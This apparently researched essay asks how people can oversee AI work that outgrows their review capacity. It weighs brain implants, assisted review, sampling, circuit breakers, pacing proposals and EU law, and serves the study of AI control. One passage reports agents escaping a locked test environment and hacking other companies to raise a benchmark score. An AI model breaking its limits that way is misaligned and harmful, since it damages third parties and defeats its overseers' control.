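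For brain implants, the longest-running measure of progress is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. *Mutual generation in neuronal activity across the brain via deep neural approach* puts the doubling time at about seven years since the 1950s, close to Stevenson and Kording's estimate. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* compares this trend to Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the power of computer chips, though the number of neurons has grown much more slowly. The best scores for cursor control have improved at a similar pace, doubling about every six years since 2017.

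Work that doubles every seven months grows about 4,000-fold in the time the number of neurons doubles once, and work that doubles every four months grows about two-million-fold. Review capacity would rise in step with the number of neurons only if the channel were the only limit. Even then, a tenfold gain would postpone exclusion by 14 months instead of 13 if work doubles every four months, and by 25 instead of 23 if it doubles every seven.

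A new recording technique could break with that trend. *Inferring neural information flow from spiking data* describes imaging methods that use fluorescent molecules and have recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, thought molecular biology might advance even faster than computers and transform how researchers get data out of the brain. But switching to a better technique would be another one-off gain, and matching AI would require sustained growth some ten to twenty times as fast as the historical trend. Kording also expected better recording to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. The comprehension view predicts a similar shift for overseers.

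AI-assisted review is a more serious objection to the formula, because the tools could improve as fast as the systems they check. If AI critics, summaries and proof checkers doubled an overseer's capacity every time the work doubled, she would never be overloaded.

Amdahl's law also applies here. Suppose AI took over the pharmacist's entire check except for a two-minute decision at the end. She would be 21 times as fast, which would postpone her exclusion by 17 and a half months at d = 4 or 31 at d = 7, far more than any interface could. But further improvements in the AI would then add nothing, because they wouldn't shorten her two minutes. For her to keep up indefinitely, her own part of each check would have to keep halving. Starting from 41.5 minutes and halving every four months, it would be under five seconds after three years. She might still be able to press a button in that time,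 but she couldn't have a real effect on what the AI did.

Assisted review can therefore keep pace only if people stop checking every item, or if the machine's verdict is so reliable that they don't need to. Lean is that reliable for mathematical proofs, but AI critics aren't yet for ordinary work. More powerful critics won't necessarily let people review more work at the same reliability, since Engels and colleagues found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system's capability lead over its overseer grew.

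### If growth slows

No exponential trend lasts forever, and AI could run short of computing power, electricity or useful training data. If growth stopped, a fixed gain in review capacity could be enough. Suppose the work grew another 500-fold after matching people's capacity, then levelled off. A thousandfold gain would prevent overload permanently, while a 1.38-fold gain would only delay it by a few weeks or months.

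A large gain would also last longer if the work grew by a constant amount instead of compounding. If the work rose by today's amount every four months, a tenfold gain would last three years, not 13 months.

METR looked for signs of a slowdown in its data and found none. It says an exponential curve fits the period from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. An S-shaped curve that eventually flattens is harder to rule out, because its early part looks exponential. METR notes that fitting such a curve to the early part alone can give wildly different estimates of where it will level off. An organisation therefore can't use the present trend to tell whether a given gain in capacity will be enough.

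### What a delay is worth

A finite delay may be enough. The interface's eventual failure won't matter if researchers first find reliable ways to make AI systems safe, or to check their work without a person reading it, before human review is overwhelmed. Anthropic makes a similar case for having the option to slow AI development, which The Decoder quotes it as saying would help "societal structures and alignment research to keep up".

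The value of the delay depends on when those methods are likely to arrive. Suppose overload is otherwise imminent and the methods are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The pharmacist's 1.9 months would then raise the chance that they arrive in time by less than 2 percentage points, while Musk's 66 months would raise it by 55. On these assumptions, implants would be close to useless as a safety measure if comprehension limits oversight, but one of the best available if channel bandwidth does.

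That calculation may undervalue short delays, because AI could speed up safety research along with its other work. If monthly research output doubles as fast as the work needing review, most of the research completed before overload happens in the last few months. With a doubling time of d months, delaying overload by d × log2(k) months multiplies the total research completed by k. A perfect interface would delay overload at the pharmacist's hospital by only 1.9 months, but if every overseer gained the same delay, researchers could complete 38% more safety research before people fell behind.

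However, someone has to check that research too. AI systems would do much of the extra work, and a flawed safety method that passes review could do more harm than no method at all. If the people who understand the research are also the ones running out of time, the extra 38% gives them more to check.

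## Whether people must keep up with everything AI does

People already oversee many things they never inspect in full, though both the channel view and the comprehension view assume that oversight has to match the pace of AI's output. A tax office audits a small share of returns, and a company's board votes on mergers but not on routine purchases. Overseers of AI could likewise check a random sample of its work, rule only on the most important decisions, or slow the AI enough for people to judge what it does.

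### Checking a random sample

Suppose 1% of an AI system's actions are faulty and an overseer checks n of them at random. The chance that she finds at least one fault is

P = 1 − 0.99^n

If one in a hundred of an AI's proposals is faulty, 300 randomly chosen checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty proposal. The total number of actions doesn't affect this calculation, so 300 checks work as well for a billion actions as for a hundred thousand. At 41.5 minutes each, the checks would take a pharmacist about 26 working days. If she found nothing wrong, she could be fairly confident that fewer than one proposal in a hundred was faulty.

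Checking a sample of actions catches common faults but misses rare disasters, because rare faults take far more checks to find. An overseer has to check about 3n actions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in n actions. For a fault that occurs once in a million actions, that is about three million checks, which would take the pharmacist more than 1,000 years of full-time work, or 750 years with a perfect interface.

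A filter can help if people know roughly what a disaster would look like. If software flagged one proposal in every thousand and all the disastrous ones were among them, one flagged proposal in a thousand would be disastrous. About 3,000 checks, a year's work, would then be enough. But if the filter missed a kind of disaster that nobody had thought of, the pharmacist would again need three million checks.

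Sampling also lets unchecked work take effect. If the pharmacist checks eleven proposals a day, she will take about nine days on average to find the first faulty one, whether there are 100 proposals a day or 100,000. By then, about nine faulty proposals will have gone into use at the lower volume and about 9,000 at the higher one, doing a thousand times as much harm.

She also has to understand every proposal in the sample. If she notices only 80% of the faults, she needs 373 checks instead of 300 to reach 95%. If she notices 39%, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment described earlier, she needs 767. If she doesn't know enough to recognise the fault, no sample is large enough. But because the number of checks no longer grows with the output, she has time to spend two hours on each or ask a kidney specialist.

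### Keeping the important decisions

Another option is for people to decide only on goals, limits and irreversible steps. The hospital could tell its agent what the warnings are for, forbid it to change the warnings for certain drugs, and make it ask the pharmacist before deleting any records. The agent would do everything else on its own.

Many developers already work somewhat like this, giving their agents standing instructions and lists of things never to delete. People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously, judging by how often users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans. However, a plan may also give them more to object to.

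The arrangement will last only if the number of reserved decisions doesn't grow with the output. Suppose five of the hundred proposals that reach the pharmacist each day involve an irreversible step. She can check eleven a day, so she has time for all five. But if that share stays the same and the number of proposals doubles every four months, she will fall behind in less than five months, when the total passes 220 a day. Decisions about goals and limits don't multiply this way, because the hospital needs one policy on dropping warnings whether its agents write a hundred proposals a day or a million.

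Someone also has to pick out the irreversible steps, and even a routine set-up script may contain one. If the agent picks them out, the pharmacist depends on its judgment, and if she does it herself, she is back to reading all hundred proposals.

The limits must also hold when an agent could score higher by breaking them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. People had chosen the goal and set the limits, but the agents broke the limits to pursue the goal.

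People can easily send the one-bit command to stop agents like these, but it is hard to notice in time what the agents are doing and to know that it is a reason to stop them.

### How stock markets stop themselves

Stock exchanges have a similar problem, because computers trade faster than anyone can follow. They address it with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a steep fall in prices. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that these are for falls that could "exhaust market liquidity", meaning sellers can no longer find buyers. Falls in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trigger the halts at thresholds listed in Nasdaq's *MWCB FAQ*.

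| Fall since the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

On 9 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening. Trading stopped for about 15 minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020). It was the first such halt since 1997.

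People had decided years earlier, when they had time to argue about it, how large a fall should halt trading. On the day, a computer only had to compare one number with another, so nobody had to notice the fall, judge how serious it was or press a button. The halt gave traders time to think, but it didn't remove their reasons for selling. The index closed 7.6% down, and the circuit breakers halted trading three more times that month.

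The hospital could build something similar. Its software might suspend any new rule that cut the day's warnings by more than a fifth, and restore the old rule until the pharmacist had investigated. That would catch a rule that silenced nearly every warning. But if the software normally gives 400 warnings a day and the new rule drops a vital one that appears twice, the total falls by only half a percent and the rule stays in place. Most mistakes by AI don't show up in a single public number the way a market crash does. To choose a better number to monitor, the hospital would need someone who understood the danger in advance, though that person would have to work it out only once.

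Stopping is also safer in a market than in many other settings, because traders keep whatever they own when trading halts. An agent that stops halfway through moving patient records, however, may leave some in the old system and some in the new. Designers therefore have to plan a safe way for an agent to stop, and then test it. Stock exchanges also test their trading halts. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds certain firms that they must take part in at least one industry-wide test every year.

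A market-wide halt applies to every stock at once, so no trader loses business to a rival who keeps going. An AI company that stopped on its own could lose business to competitors that didn't stop.

### Slowing the machines

Pacing means slowing AI development so that people have time to understand and control the results. In the postponement formula, pacing lengthens d, the doubling time, while a better interface raises k, the overseer's capacity, once. If the work doubled every eight months instead of every four, any gain in human capacity would last twice as long.

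In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI's abilities could accelerate beyond people's capacity to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted the ability to slow development, not an immediate pause.

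Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from earlier ones. He accepts that in 2023 there was no good answer to opponents of a slowdown who asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument is about comprehension, because the extra time would go into understanding the models.

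In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to enforce this. The law's most concrete measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily, and it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

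A regulator would need to know when the wait begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. The wait would begin that day, and until it ended staff could use the model only for safety testing, unless the auditor allowed an emergency exception. The wait might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90, partly because some problems, such as those that arise in swarms of agents or on long tasks, take longer to find.

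Forecasters expect the waiting period to delay AI progress by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

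Critics who want a larger slowdown find the voluntary version especially weak. Gould and Bostock estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

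Still, the 126-day wait is longer than the two or three months a perfect interface would gain the pharmacist, and it requires no new technology. But it wouldn't shorten her queue, because it delays future models while the present ones keep writing a hundred proposals a day. The hospital would have to accept only eleven a day to match the number she can judge. It could start doing that tomorrow, but it would lose any good ideas in the other 89.

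In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of a limit on time. Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote the pair's reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Altman and Brockman thus accept that comprehension limits oversight, even of AI perfectly aligned with what people want.

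### Who would slow down first

Competition is the main obstacle to pacing. The laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each gains by keeping its pace whatever the others do. The pressure also grows as AI speeds up, as the example of the company with five hours of approvals showed. Anthropic concedes that if one company paused alone, it would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

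The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk has since backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal, as have Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month. But VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

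Anthropic's six-week delay shows that one company can slow down a little without waiting for the rest. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so it may have hurt Anthropic more than it helped everyone else.

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, China might not. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that a slowdown probably has to be international.

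David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, objects to requiring pacing by law. In September he told the companies that they were free to slow down but should stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that market pressure and product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, already discipline them. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of complying and firms with many small custom models can't.

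The cost argument has some force against compulsory audits and risk assessments, but little against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with much greater abilities. A start-up that adapted a small model for hospital pharmacies would not have to wait. One advantage of liability over official approval is that nobody has to judge a model before its release, which people find hard. But liability makes companies pay only after the harm, so it is a poor protection against irreversible mistakes. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

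### What the law requires

European law doesn't require people to keep up with everything AI does. Article 14 of the AI Act requires, among other things, that the overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. It mostly doesn't specify how many outputs they must check, so an organisation could check a sample or reserve certain decisions for people. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

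These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. If AI's output doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay for the Annex III uses.

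Critics say an organisation can satisfy the rule without overseeing AI effectively. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. It warns that oversight "becomes a signature" once overseers are too out of practice to do the work unaided. European data protection law is stricter on this point, since regulators interpret it as requiring a reviewer with the authority to overrule a decision and the knowledge to weigh the evidence.

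The article recommends that the law require proof that overseers can override the system competently. An inspector could start with the hospital's records. If the pharmacist approved all hundred proposals in an eight-hour day, she averaged less than five minutes on each, half the time she needs to read one. The inspector could then plant errors in the proposals and count how many she misses.
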